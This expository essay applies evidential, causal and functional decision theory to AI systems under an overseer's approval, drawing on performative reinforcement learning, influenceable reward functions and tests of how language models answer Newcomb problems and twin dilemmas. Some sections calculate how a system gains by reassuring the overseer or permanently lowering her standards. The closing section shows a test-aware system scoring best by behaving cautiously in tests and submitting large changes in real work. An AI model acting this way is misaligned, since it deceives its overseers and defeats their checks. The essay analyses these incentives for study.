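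In his definitions, EDT and CDT maximise averages over the population. An agent who follows his new "personal decision theory" instead maximises her expectation of her own utility:

choose the act a that maximises E(U(a, ε) given ε; m),

where m is her model. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would be happy only if they smoked, and 40 per cent only if they didn't, with happiness worth 1 and unhappiness 0. If everyone followed CDT, they would all smoke, and the average would be 0.6. Under personal decision theory, each person would do what suits her and the average would be 1.

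Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than this one, assuming that the models people use to apply each theory are correct and that a theory affects their utility only through the acts it leads to. For personal decision theory, with a correct model, each agent knows exactly what she would get from each act. She can hardly do better than choose the best one, so the theorem has little bearing on choice under uncertainty. The contrast with CDT is also smaller than it looks, since philosophers usually apply CDT to an agent's credences about her own situation. Sjölander suspects that some of them had the personal version in mind.

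Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because a person's theory may affect the prediction as well as the act. Let x be the sum in the open box and z the million. CDT and personal decision theory both favour two boxes, and EDT favours one if the predictor is accurate enough. Sjölander adds the assumption that theories recommending the same act lead to the same predictions. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT then does better if

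Δ < x/z,

which is 0.001 with the usual sums. If the predictor goes by age, sex and education, changing people's decision theory will not change her predictions. Δ is then 0, and CDT does better by $1,000. If she can read their brain activity and Δ is 0.9, EDT does better by $899,000.

Δ is a causal effect, but EDT favours taking one box because of a correlation. If education influences both the choices people make and the predictions, the correlation may be strong even though Δ is 0. In a population of evidentialists, each person would then give up $1,000 and get nothing in return.

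The same measure applies to the bettor. Suppose the probability of a strong opponent would be 0.5 + δ if everyone followed a theory that favours the Big Bet, and 0.5 - δ if everyone followed one that favours the Small Bet. The Big Bet would then average -80δ and the Small Bet +8δ, so the measure favours theories that recommend the Small Bet whenever δ is positive. At δ = 0.25, the averages are the earlier figures of -20 and +2.

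E(U(d)) is a reasonable measure for a legislator deciding what schools should teach. But a causalist can accept it for that purpose without changing her advice to a pupil who is already standing in front of the boxes.

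## How an overseer's reaction enters an AI system's expected utility

An AI system that submits its work for approval is in much the same position as the bettor. Suppose a coding system can submit either a large or a small change to a program, and an overseer (a person or another system) accepts or rejects it. Let W now be the event that the overseer accepts. The large change corresponds to the Big Bet and the small change to the Small Bet.

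| | Overseer accepts (W) | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Large change | +100 | -100 |
| Small change | +10 | -10 |

If the overseer accepts 40 per cent of large changes and 60 per cent of small ones, a large change is worth -20 and a small one +2, the same as the bets. A system that assumed 60 per cent for both would wrongly value the large change at +20. Whether the decision rules agree on the small change depends on why the overseer accepts large changes less often.

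### Two routes to closer checking

Assume that a close check passes 30 per cent of changes and a light check passes 70 per cent, whatever their size. On the causal route, the overseer sees the size of the change and then chooses a close check for 75 per cent of large changes and 25 per cent of small ones. As with the bettor's strong and weak opponents, a large change then has a 0.4 chance of acceptance and a small one 0.6.

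On the predictive route, the overseer chose the level of checking before the system began work, using tests that forecast whether it would submit a small or a large change. If the tests forecast a large change, the overseer chose close checking. If the forecasts are right 75 per cent of the time, the probabilities are again 0.4 and 0.6. But submitting a small change does not loosen the checking, because the overseer has already chosen it.

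| | Causal route | Predictive route |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | small change | small change |
| CDT | small change | large change if a close check is less than 50 per cent likely, otherwise small |
| FDT | small change | small change if the tests depend on how the system decides, otherwise as CDT |

AI systems are easier to predict accurately than people. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that the predictor may have the system's source code. Unlike a forecast based on the developer's reputation, a test that runs a copy of the same model on similar tasks is close to the case FDT was designed for, since the copy computes the same function. The link between the copy's decisions and the system's is weaker if the copy recognises the test and decides differently as a result.

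Many overseers will use both routes. Suppose the overseer has fixed the level of checking in advance, but large changes also look riskier at either level. A close check passes 20 per cent of large changes and 50 per cent of small ones, and a light check passes 60 and 70 per cent. If q is the probability of a close check, the large change is worth 20 - 80q under CDT and the small one 4 - 4q, so the large change is better only if q is below about 0.21. But q is at least 0.25 conditional on either choice. The system therefore prefers the small change whatever it expects to do, and the instability in the bettor's case does not arise. A fairly modest reaction to visible size is enough to make the rules agree.

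### What reinforcement learning already allows for

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R and a transition function T(s′ given s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A state here is the situation at one moment, not something outside the agent's control as in Savage's theory. If acceptance and rejection are the possible next states, the expected reward of an action is

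Σ T(s′ given s, a) × R(s′),

which is -20 for the large change and +2 for the small one. Nothing in this formula prevents an action from influencing the overseer.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) list several other assumptions of the model, including that the agent can freely select its actions, that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the transition probabilities do not change over time. They find these reasonable if the state can be as large as the physical universe, since the laws of physics don't change. In practice, designers use a much smaller state, which may leave out the overseer's memory of what the system has done. The system's past actions can then change the transition probabilities.

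### Where independence comes back

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced models in which transitions and rewards depend on the policy in use. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describe ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which both are fixed. They distinguish two goals. A performatively optimal policy scores highest when each policy is evaluated in the environment that policy would bring about. A policy is performatively stable if, in the environment it brings about, no other policy would score higher.

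To see the difference, suppose the overseer watches what share of a system's changes are large. If the share is y, the overseer accepts a fraction 0.6 - 0.2y of everything the system submits, whatever its size. A policy that makes a share x of its changes large is then worth

V(x, y) = (10 + 90x) × (0.2 - 0.4y)

per change, where the first factor is the average stake and the second is the chance of acceptance minus the chance of rejection.

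Suppose the developers retrain the system each time against the acceptance rate that its last version produced. If that version submitted only small changes, the rate is 0.6 and large changes look better. Once the system submits only large changes, the rate falls to 0.4 and small ones look better. The system's value therefore alternates between +2 and -20, with an average of -9. The only stable policy is to make half the changes large, just as the deliberating bettor's credence settles at 0.5, and this policy has a value of 0. To find the optimal policy, we set y equal to x and maximise 2 + 14x - 36x². The maximum is about +3.4, reached when about 19 per cent of changes are large. This is better than submitting only small changes because a few large ones raise the average stake considerably and lower acceptance only a little.

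The stable policy falls short because the definition of stability leaves out a rival policy's own effect on the environment, as Mandal (2026) notes in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*. This is the student's omission, applied to whole policies. Chen and Huang instead estimate how performance changes when the environment responds to slightly altered policies. Their method is guaranteed to reach the optimum only if that response is smooth and fairly weak, which rules out an overseer who tolerates large changes up to some limit and then suddenly checks everything. Mandal proves that without this assumption a learner can still reach a weak, local form of stability. But he also constructs an environment in which the learner can reach local stability exactly, yet for every mixture of policies some rival would do clearly better.

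Another way to include the response is to model it. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a simulation of approval decisions, compares a learner that treats the transitions as fixed with one that credits each decision with its effect on the population's later states. An AI system using the second method would need a model of how its overseer reacts. The timing of the reaction also matters. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment that adjusts gradually to the deployed policy. If the overseer adjusts slowly, a system that has reached an acceptance rate of 0.6 with small changes can submit large ones worth almost +20 each until the overseer adjusts.

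Training on stored data also assumes independence. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) observes that in offline reinforcement learning, where the system learns from existing records, the deployed policy does not affect the environment. It adds that work on changing environments usually assumes that the changes are unrelated to the policy. Records from a cautious system may therefore show how overseers treated an occasional large change, but not how they would treat a system that submits large changes every day.

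Developers often train a reward model to predict the overseer's judgements and use its scores as the reward. This evaluator may be the part that reacts to the system. If developers freeze it, the standard stays the same while the system learns. If it keeps learning, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) explains that the policy determines which behaviour the evaluator observes, and the evaluator influences how the next policy learns. A higher score under the revised reward then does not by itself show that the system has improved.

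Human feedback can depend on the policy even when the person's standards stay the same. A trainer may praise a mediocre result from a beginner and criticise the same result from an expert. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes COACH, a method that treats feedback as an advantage instead of a reward attached to the action itself. An advantage measures how much better an action is than the system's usual behaviour.

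### Evidence from one act or from a whole policy

A system that acts repeatedly also has to decide whether its future acts count as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter define three rules for this setting. Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e what the agent observes next, and u(e) its utility. Each rule values an act by

V(h, a) = Σ P(e) × [u(e) + value of continuing after e],

and they differ only in P(e):

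Action-evidential: P(e) = μ(e given h, a)

Policy-evidential: P(e) = μ(e given h, a and the acts the policy prescribes later)

Causal: P(e) = μ(e given h, do(a)).

Here μ is the agent's model of its environment, which includes the agent. The model contains a hidden state that may influence both the agent's acts and its observations, as the level of checking does on the predictive route. The action-evidential agent updates its beliefs about this state on the act it is considering, and the policy-evidential agent updates on its whole plan. The causal agent updates only on the past. There is no separate policy-causal rule, because setting future acts by intervention provides no evidence about the hidden state.

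Since past acts count as evidence under all three rules, a causal agent's caution can lead it to take risks. Suppose it gives close checking a probability of 0.5 and submits a small change. If light checking makes small changes three times as likely as close checking does, the probability of close checking falls to 0.25 before any verdict arrives. At 0.25, the next large change is worth +20 and the next small one +2.

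In one of the paper's examples, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. A doctor can remove the parasite. Seeing the doctor has a utility of -4, illness -10 and petting a kitten 1. An agent that doesn't see the doctor will certainly meet a kitten if it is healthy, and has a 20 per cent chance of meeting one if it is infected. Infected agents pet the kitten 80 per cent of the time and healthy ones only 20 per cent, so an agent following either evidential rule decides not to pet it. The action-evidential agent values staying away from the doctor at about -4.3, so it goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent takes its plan not to pet as evidence that it is healthy. It values staying away at about -3.5, so it doesn't go. The causal agent would pet the kitten, but it values staying away at 0.5 × (-10) + 0.6 × 1 = -4.4, so it also goes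 to the doctor.

The figure of -3.5 depends on an odd detail of the model. An agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten must still choose between two equally likely acts, neither of which has any consequences. Requiring the agent to follow its policy in this choice halves the weight of those histories, which makes infection look less likely. Without this choice, staying away would be worth about -5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would also see the doctor.

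An example with an overseer avoids this problem. Suppose the overseer has already chosen light checking if tests forecast that the system would keep full logs of its work, and close checking otherwise. The forecasts are right 75 per cent of the time, and the two levels are equally likely at the start. The system slightly prefers to keep full logs at either level of checking. Before it does so, it must submit a draft with a fault that will lose it 10 units of utility under close checking. It can avoid this loss by giving up 4 units to fix the fault. Fixing the draft is no evidence about the level of checking, so the action-evidential agent expects to lose 5 units if it leaves the fault, and therefore fixes it. The causal agent does the same. The policy-evidential agent counts its plan to keep logs as evidence of light checking, so it expects to lose only 2.5 units and leaves the fault.

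The policy-evidential agent is not obviously making a mistake. If the system already knows that it will keep logs, that knowledge is evidence about what the tests showed, and a causal agent could use it too. The agents disagree here because in this model the causal agent is uncertain about its own future acts.

### When the overseer's standards change

So far, the system's act has changed the probability of acceptance but not the standard by which the overseer judges the work. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the standard change as well. Their dynamic-reward MDP adds a parameter θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes whatever affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function becomes

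T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a),

so an action can change both the situation and the person, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, he values being left alone at +10 and being shown the theories at -100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values being shown more at +100 and being left alone at -100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. Over three steps, the total reward depends on whose standard we use:

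| Standard used for each step | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that step (real-time reward) | -100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +30 |
| Bob's at the start (initial reward) | -300 | +30 |
| Bob's at the end (final reward) | +300 | +30 |

The instruction to "maximise expected reward" doesn't specify which of these rows to use. The same ambiguity arises when an overseer first insists on reading every line and, after months of enormous changes, settles for a summary. With a rule that tracks dependence, the system can predict how its acts will alter her standards, but the rule doesn't determine whether her earlier or later standards should count.

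Carroll and colleagues argue that developers who use existing methods make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems that add up clicks as they occur come closest to using real-time reward. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it can amount to using the initial reward. Training a language model on people's comparisons of finished answers resembles using the final reward, because people judge an answer after it may have persuaded them.

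Including θ in the state, as one would include the level of checking, lets an ordinary MDP represent the change, but the designer still has to say what reward a step receives when the standards before and after it would score it differently. The obvious choice is to use the standard in force at that step, which is real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can represent any such choice once the designer has made it, provided the state may include the full history.

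They also show why we can't make the choice from the mathematics alone. In a second example with the same numbers, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise, which she dislikes until she has more energy and then welcomes. Many people would approve of this influence and object to what happens to Bob, even though the two decision problems are identical. An overseer can likewise become more lenient because she has learned that a kind of change is safe or because she is exhausted.

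Keeping the initial standard would lock in any mistakes in it and can still leave the system with reasons to influence the person. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that maximises reward by his initial standard encourages him to become a poet and keeps him there, even though his later self rates that life -10 at every step.

Later work broadens the problem but still leaves a choice to make. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat alignment as control over how preferences develop. They want people to endorse the changes on reflection and to be protected from manipulation, so someone must still decide which influence is acceptable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies populations and warns that a system strongly aligned with people's historical preferences becomes less suitable as their environment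 changes.

An earlier paper, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), describes what restoring act-state independence would require. It calls a learning process uninfluenceable if background facts about the environment completely determine what the system learns about its reward. The correct standard could then serve as one of Savage's states, with the same probability whichever act the agent chooses. But a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly fail even a weaker condition, unriggability. An agent may then accept less reward by every candidate standard to push its learning towards one that is easier to satisfy.

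### An act that reassures the overseer

Now suppose the system can also reassure the overseer before submitting a change. This raises the probability of acceptance to 0.9, regardless of the size of the change or how closely the overseer had planned to check it.

| | Large change | Small change |
|---|---|---|
| Without reassurance | -20 | +2 |
| With reassurance | 0.9 × 100 - 0.1 × 100 = +80 | 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 10 = +8 |

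The best plan is to reassure the overseer and submit the large change. EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend it, because reassurance causes acceptance. They agree even on the predictive route, where CDT had no stable answer before, because reassurance makes the earlier forecast irrelevant even though the system can't change it. A system that treated acceptance as fixed would see no benefit in reassurance, but it would also repeat the original mistake of valuing the large change at +20. A system that tracks how acceptance depends on its acts avoids that mistake, but the same calculation makes influencing the overseer worth up to 78 units of effort.

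Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Reassuring the overseer meets both conditions. They distinguish this observed reward from the intended reward, which reflects the task the designers wanted done. Suppose 40 per cent of large changes are sound, and without reassurance the overseer accepts exactly those. If reassurance leads her to accept 90 per cent, at least 50 per cent of all large changes are both unsound and accepted. If a sound change is worth +100 to her, an unsound one -100 and a rejected one 0, her expected value falls from +40 to at most -10, while the system's rises to +80.

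Some reassurance is useful. If the system ran further tests and fixed what they revealed, so that 90 per cent of its large changes were sound, the overseer would be right to accept more of them. But the system's formula contains only the probability of acceptance, which is 0.9 whether the system has improved the work or flattered the overseer, so the system will choose whichever takes less effort.

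Suppose reassurance reduces the system's utility by 100 once but permanently lowers the overseer's standards, so that every later large change is worth +80. Over n changes, the system gets 80n - 100 instead of the 2n it would get from small changes, so reassurance gives a higher total with two or more changes. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for real-time reward when there are two possible standards and the change between them is irreversible. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before it, then influencing the person is optimal over a long enough period. By the overseer's original standard, however, each large change in the example would have only a 0.4 chance of acceptance and be worth -20.

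## Which decision rule a trained system ends up following

Whether the coding system should submit a large or a small change sometimes depended on whether it followed EDT, CDT or FDT. Developers don't write any of these rules into a modern AI system. They repeatedly reward some behaviour and adjust the system. The trained system may act as EDT recommends in one setting and as CDT recommends in another, depending on how the developers compute the reward and what the training process holds fixed.

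### An overseer who scores the act

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies agents that choose the act they expect an overseer to score highest. The overseer tries to score each act by the utility it achieves. The agent needs a decision rule to work out which act will score highest, and the overseer needs another to estimate the utility of acts whose results she may not see.

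Suppose such an agent faces Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. In one version, the overseer sees how much money the agent got and uses it as the score, so her view of what the act indicates makes no difference. An EDT agent expects a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, so it takes one. A CDT agent expects taking both to score 1,000 more than taking one, whatever the second box contains, so it takes both.

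In the other version, the overseer never learns what was in the box, so she scores only the act. If she uses the probability that the box is full given the act, she awards 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. A CDT agent that knows this will take one box, because its act causes the score even though it doesn't cause the million. If the overseer follows CDT and thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, she awards 500,000 and 501,000, and even an EDT agent takes both.

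| | EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sees the money | one box | both boxes |
| Overseer sees only the act and scores it by EDT | one box | one box |
| Overseer sees only the act and scores it by CDT | both boxes | both boxes |

The agent follows its own decision rule when its score depends on the state of the world, and the overseer's rule when the score depends only on the act. In the first case, the agent's expected score is the average of the estimates the overseer might later make, taken over everything she might observe. This average equals the agent's own estimate of the utility, which is E(U given a) for an EDT agent and E(U given do(a)) for a CDT agent. In the second case, the act fixes the score, apart from information that only the overseer has and that is independent of the act, so both kinds of agent expect the same score from each act.

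After the agent takes both boxes, an overseer who believes in CDT agrees that it probably got only $1,000, and her honest estimate of its winnings is $101,000. But if she rewards the agent according to her honest estimates, it will learn that taking one box scores better, which she thinks is the wrong choice. To make it take both, she has to award $501,000 for an act that she expects earned about a fifth of that.

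Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the overseer's decision rule to determine what the agent does must have her score the act before she observes anything new about the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If she looks at both the act and the world, the developers need to make her rule and the agent's agree. The analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world and already follows EDT or CDT, so it leaves open how training would produce either one.

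### Learning what each act is worth

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, take up that problem. Their agents start with no decision rule beyond a preference for whatever has paid well. Each keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the reward it can expect from each act in each situation. After a one-off choice that earns reward r, it updates the estimate for the act it took:

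new Q = (1 - α) × old Q + α × r,

where α is the learning rate. It usually takes the act with the highest estimate but sometimes explores another.

In the environments they study, rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as its act. One of their examples is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers don't know which it has chosen, the records may show that careful driving is better. But once a company sells thousands of careful cars, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and careful driving becomes slower and loses some of its safety advantage.

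Newcomb's problem takes this form if the predictor knows the agent's policy but not what the agent will do on a given occasion. Let x be the probability that the agent takes one box. In Bell and colleagues' version, the box contains 10 with probability x and is otherwise empty, and taking both boxes adds 5. One-boxing then earns 10x on average and two-boxing earns 10x + 5. The agent finds that two-boxing earns more whatever its current policy, so x falls to 0. If the agent started at x = 1, its average reward, 5 + 5x, falls from 10 to 5.

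If the agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, in which every act the agent takes is best given that policy. This theorem assumes that in the long run the agent chooses the acts with the highest Q-values, and that those values become accurate if the policy settles down. Under a policy that isn't ratifiable, some other act earns more than one the agent is taking, and an agent that keeps exploring will eventually learn this and change its policy.

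This looks like CDT, but the same algorithm learns to take one box if the predictor is usually right about each act, even when the agent is exploring, because taking one box then earns far more. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. The earlier *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) likewise found that simple learners in a version of Newcomb's problem settled on the act with the highest expected utility. So it can be misleading to ask which rule an algorithm implements without saying what the predictor responds to. Bell and colleagues think their own version, in which the predictor responds to the probabilities of the agent's acts, is more realistic for AI, because a system can randomise its acts while somebody with its source code can still work out the probabilities.

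### The two betting cases as learning problems

If the forecaster responds to the share of Big Bets in the learner's policy, the average rewards are the utilities that the deliberating bettor calculated, with this share in place of her credence that she would bet big. With the reversed forecaster, who sends a weak opponent when he expects the Big Bet, a learner that starts out betting small loses about 2 each time. Exploration doesn't help, because a rare Big Bet under a policy of betting small usually meets the strong opponent and loses 20 on average. The learner's estimates are accurate, but it never learns that always betting big would earn +20.

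With the original forecaster, the only ratifiable policy is to mix the bets equally, which earns 0. An agent that always takes the act with the highest estimate, apart from occasional exploration, can't keep to this mixture, so it never converges. Bell and colleagues prove that if the frequencies of its bets still settle, any bets it keeps taking a positive share of the time must earn the same when it takes them consistently. Consistent big betting earns -20 and consistent small betting earns +2, so it can't keep taking both. They also show that it can't settle on the Big Bet alone if it keeps exploring in the normal way.

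Suppose the learner averages all its past results for each bet. While it bets small, its rare exploratory Big Bets earn +20 each. When the Big Bet's average rises above 2, the learner switches to it, starts losing 20 each time, and soon switches back. This switching keeps the average near 2, which means that about 11 in every 20 Big Bets are exploratory and the other 9 are deliberate. If the learner explores the Big Bet 1 per cent of the time, it will take that bet about 1.8 per cent of the time overall. It therefore averages about +2 without settling on a policy, while a learner that converged to the ratifiable mixture would average 0.

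Another common method, softmax, chooses each act with a probability that rises smoothly with its Q-value and concentrates on the best act as a "temperature" falls, so the agent can mix between acts. In a version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the only ratifiable policy, which is also optimal, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Bell and colleagues' softmax agents reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-act problem whose only ratifiable policy is an equal mixture, and proved that under certain conditions the agent almost surely never converges, because learning pushes it further away when it is near that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors with a penalty of 10 for losing, against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, their simulated agents kept oscillating, though they couldn't prove that this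 continues forever.

These failures arise because the learner assigns values to individual acts and not to the policy that chooses them. A learner can instead try a whole policy, record its average reward, and then try another. With the reversed forecaster, it would find that always betting big earns +20. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. They think it is still unclear how practical it would be to learn the value of every possible policy. Their own results cover fairly simple learners, and they leave policy-gradient and model-based learning, which are closer to the methods behind current systems, to later research.

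### Retraining a forecast that people act on

The earlier distinction between stable and optimal policies in reinforcement learning came from work on forecasting. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

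Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on its predictions. Write L(θ′, D(θ)) for the average error of another model, θ′, on those data. Then

θ is stable if no θ′ makes L(θ′, D(θ)) smaller than L(θ, D(θ));

θ is optimal if no θ′ makes L(θ′, D(θ′)) smaller than L(θ, D(θ)).

The test for stability holds the data fixed while varying the model, just as CDT holds the prediction fixed in Newcomb's problem. Perdomo and colleagues treat any change in the data as an effect of intervening to set the model. So for a developer choosing which model to deploy, the data depend causally on that choice, even if they respond to the model's policy rather than to any single act.

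Suppose the bettor relies on a model that estimates her probability of winning, and she bets big whenever the estimate is at least 0.5. After each season, the developer retrains the model on that season's matches. With the original forecaster, the estimate alternates between 0.6 and 0.4, much as the retrained coding system alternated between large and small changes. No estimate is stable. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the result of retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

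The optimal estimate in her case, meaning the one that minimizes the error the developer trains the model to reduce, is 0.5, which is off by 0.1. But an estimate of exactly 0.5 makes her bet big, so she loses 20 on average. At 0.49, the model would be slightly less accurate, but she would win 2.

With the reversed forecaster, estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 are both stable. If the first model estimates 0.4, she bets small, wins 40 per cent of the time and loses 2 on average, and every later model also estimates 0.4. An estimate of 0.6 would make her bet big and gain 20 on average. The developer can't detect the problem by measuring accuracy, because each estimate exactly matches the win rate it produces and both have the same average squared error, 0.24.

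Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how far the data can move for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes when the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1.

The bettor who switches abruptly at 0.5 violates the condition, because a tiny change in the estimate can shift her chance of winning by 0.2. If she instead bets big half the time at an estimate of 0.5, and each 0.01 increase in the estimate raises her share of Big Bets by 4 percentage points, then ε is 0.8 with the original forecaster. Starting from 0.6, retraining gives 0.42, 0.564, 0.449 and so on towards 0.5. If each 0.01 increase raises her share by 6 points, ε is 1.2 and the swings grow until the estimate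 again alternates between 0.4 and 0.6.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, confirms that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. Retraining can also converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error meets some further conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the largest error of any model, including some in which retraining leads directly to it.

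### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

Language models learn from human writing about decision theory as well as from rewards, so people can ask them which theory they accept. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal survey of seven models that were current in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven endorsed taking one box. They also favoured smoking in the problem where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. This pair of answers fits FDT, but it also fits EDT if the model assumes that the smoker already knows she wants to smoke.

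Oesterheld and co-authors published a more systematic test in 2024, a set of multiple-choice questions now called DTBench. Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, counts 537 questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 are capability questions with objectively correct answers. For instance, a model can work out what CDT recommends in a given case without deciding whether CDT is right. The other 130 concern attitudes, such as whether the model itself recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answer. Random guessing gets 40 per cent of the capability questions right. Because a second expert checked every answer, Oesterheld and co-authors believe that a perfect model would score close to 100 per cent. Anthropic includes the capability questions in an index of reasoning on subjects where models can't easily check their answers by experiment or proof.

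The two scores are correlated across models. Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably, a trend that Oesterheld and co-authors had reported earlier. This correlation does not establish that understanding the problems better leads a model to favour EDT, because more capable models also differ in their training data and in how developers trained them.

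A model that agrees with EDT may also prefer a different theory, since EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about the same model, looked at the questions where the model did not fully agree with EDT. The commenter thought that EDT, its updateless version and FDT all gave the same answer on thirteen of them, so a preference for FDT could not explain the disagreement. On two others, plain EDT differed from both alternatives.

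### What they choose in games

A model that endorses one-boxing may not act on that view. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. They sampled ten decisions at each level. Without any information about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the score rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of its ten decisions at 80 per cent similarity, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

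In their written reasoning, the models usually argued from their own payoff, which suggests that most of the cooperation was not altruism. As similarity rose, they more often argued that a similar player would choose as they did. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, which is the causalist's argument for defecting.

A similarity score doesn't determine what an evidentialist should do, because it doesn't specify how the other player acts when the two differ. Take the earlier prison sentences: five years each if both confess, one year each if neither does, and eight years for a silent prisoner whose partner confesses and goes free. Let s be the probability that your partner chooses as you do. If he otherwise does the opposite, silence has the higher expected utility when s is above 2/3. If he otherwise confesses whatever you do, confessing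 always gets you five years, and silence is better when s is above 3/7. Kundu and colleagues found that models usually made the second assumption and occasionally the first.

Some other results fit the evidentialist reading less well. Three models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described the same relation as a difference instead of a similarity, although this change in wording should not affect an expected-utility calculation.

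In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and separated the effect of similar choices from the effect of shared identity. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. This supports the view that models respond to predictive dependence rather than shared identity, although the seven models differed considerably from one another.

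Developers can change both a model's behaviour and its stated views by training it on such games. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model, on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Training sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each one by how well it would do on average against the others, and reinforced answers that beat the group's average.

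If a share c of a large group cooperates, a cooperator scores 2c - 1 and a defector scores 2c. A defector always scores 1 more, so training makes defection more common, even though the group's average score is c and falls to 0 as cooperation disappears. The same comparison leads Bell and colleagues' learners to take both boxes, because each answer is scored against a group whose behaviour it doesn't change. If the developers had scored every answer against an identical one, cooperation would have scored 1 and defection 0, and training would have favoured cooperation.

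The training also changed the model's answers to philosophical questions. In 1,000 samples, Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Kimi called cooperating with a twin irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 afterwards. The post describes the set-up as an easy way to show that the effect is possible. It expresses doubt that developers would train a commercial model on games that mirror the twin dilemma so directly, and gives no estimate of the effect's size in ordinary multi-agent training.

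### When the model recognises the test

All these tests assume that a model would choose the same way when the choice is real. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and a question about two boxes and an infallible predictor is easy to recognise as a test. The model may also have seen many discussions of the puzzle, so its answer may reflect what people usually say about it.

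A further difficulty arises when a system can recognise tests and overseers use those tests to decide how closely to check it. Suppose that, in the coding example on the predictive route, the overseer chooses light checking if the system submits small changes during testing. Light checking passes 70 per cent of changes, so a large change is then worth +40 and a small one +4. A system that can tell tests from real work does best by submitting small changes in tests and large ones afterwards. CDT recommends this because behaviour in the test causes the lighter checking, and the level is fixed by the time the real work starts. FDT recommends it because the system can adopt one response to tests and another to real work. EDT also recommends it if the system knows how it behaved in the tests, since a large change now is no longer evidence about the level of checking. The rules gave different recommendations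 earlier only because the system's real choice was evidence about its choice in the test.

There is evidence that models can distinguish testing from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. For all six, the classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

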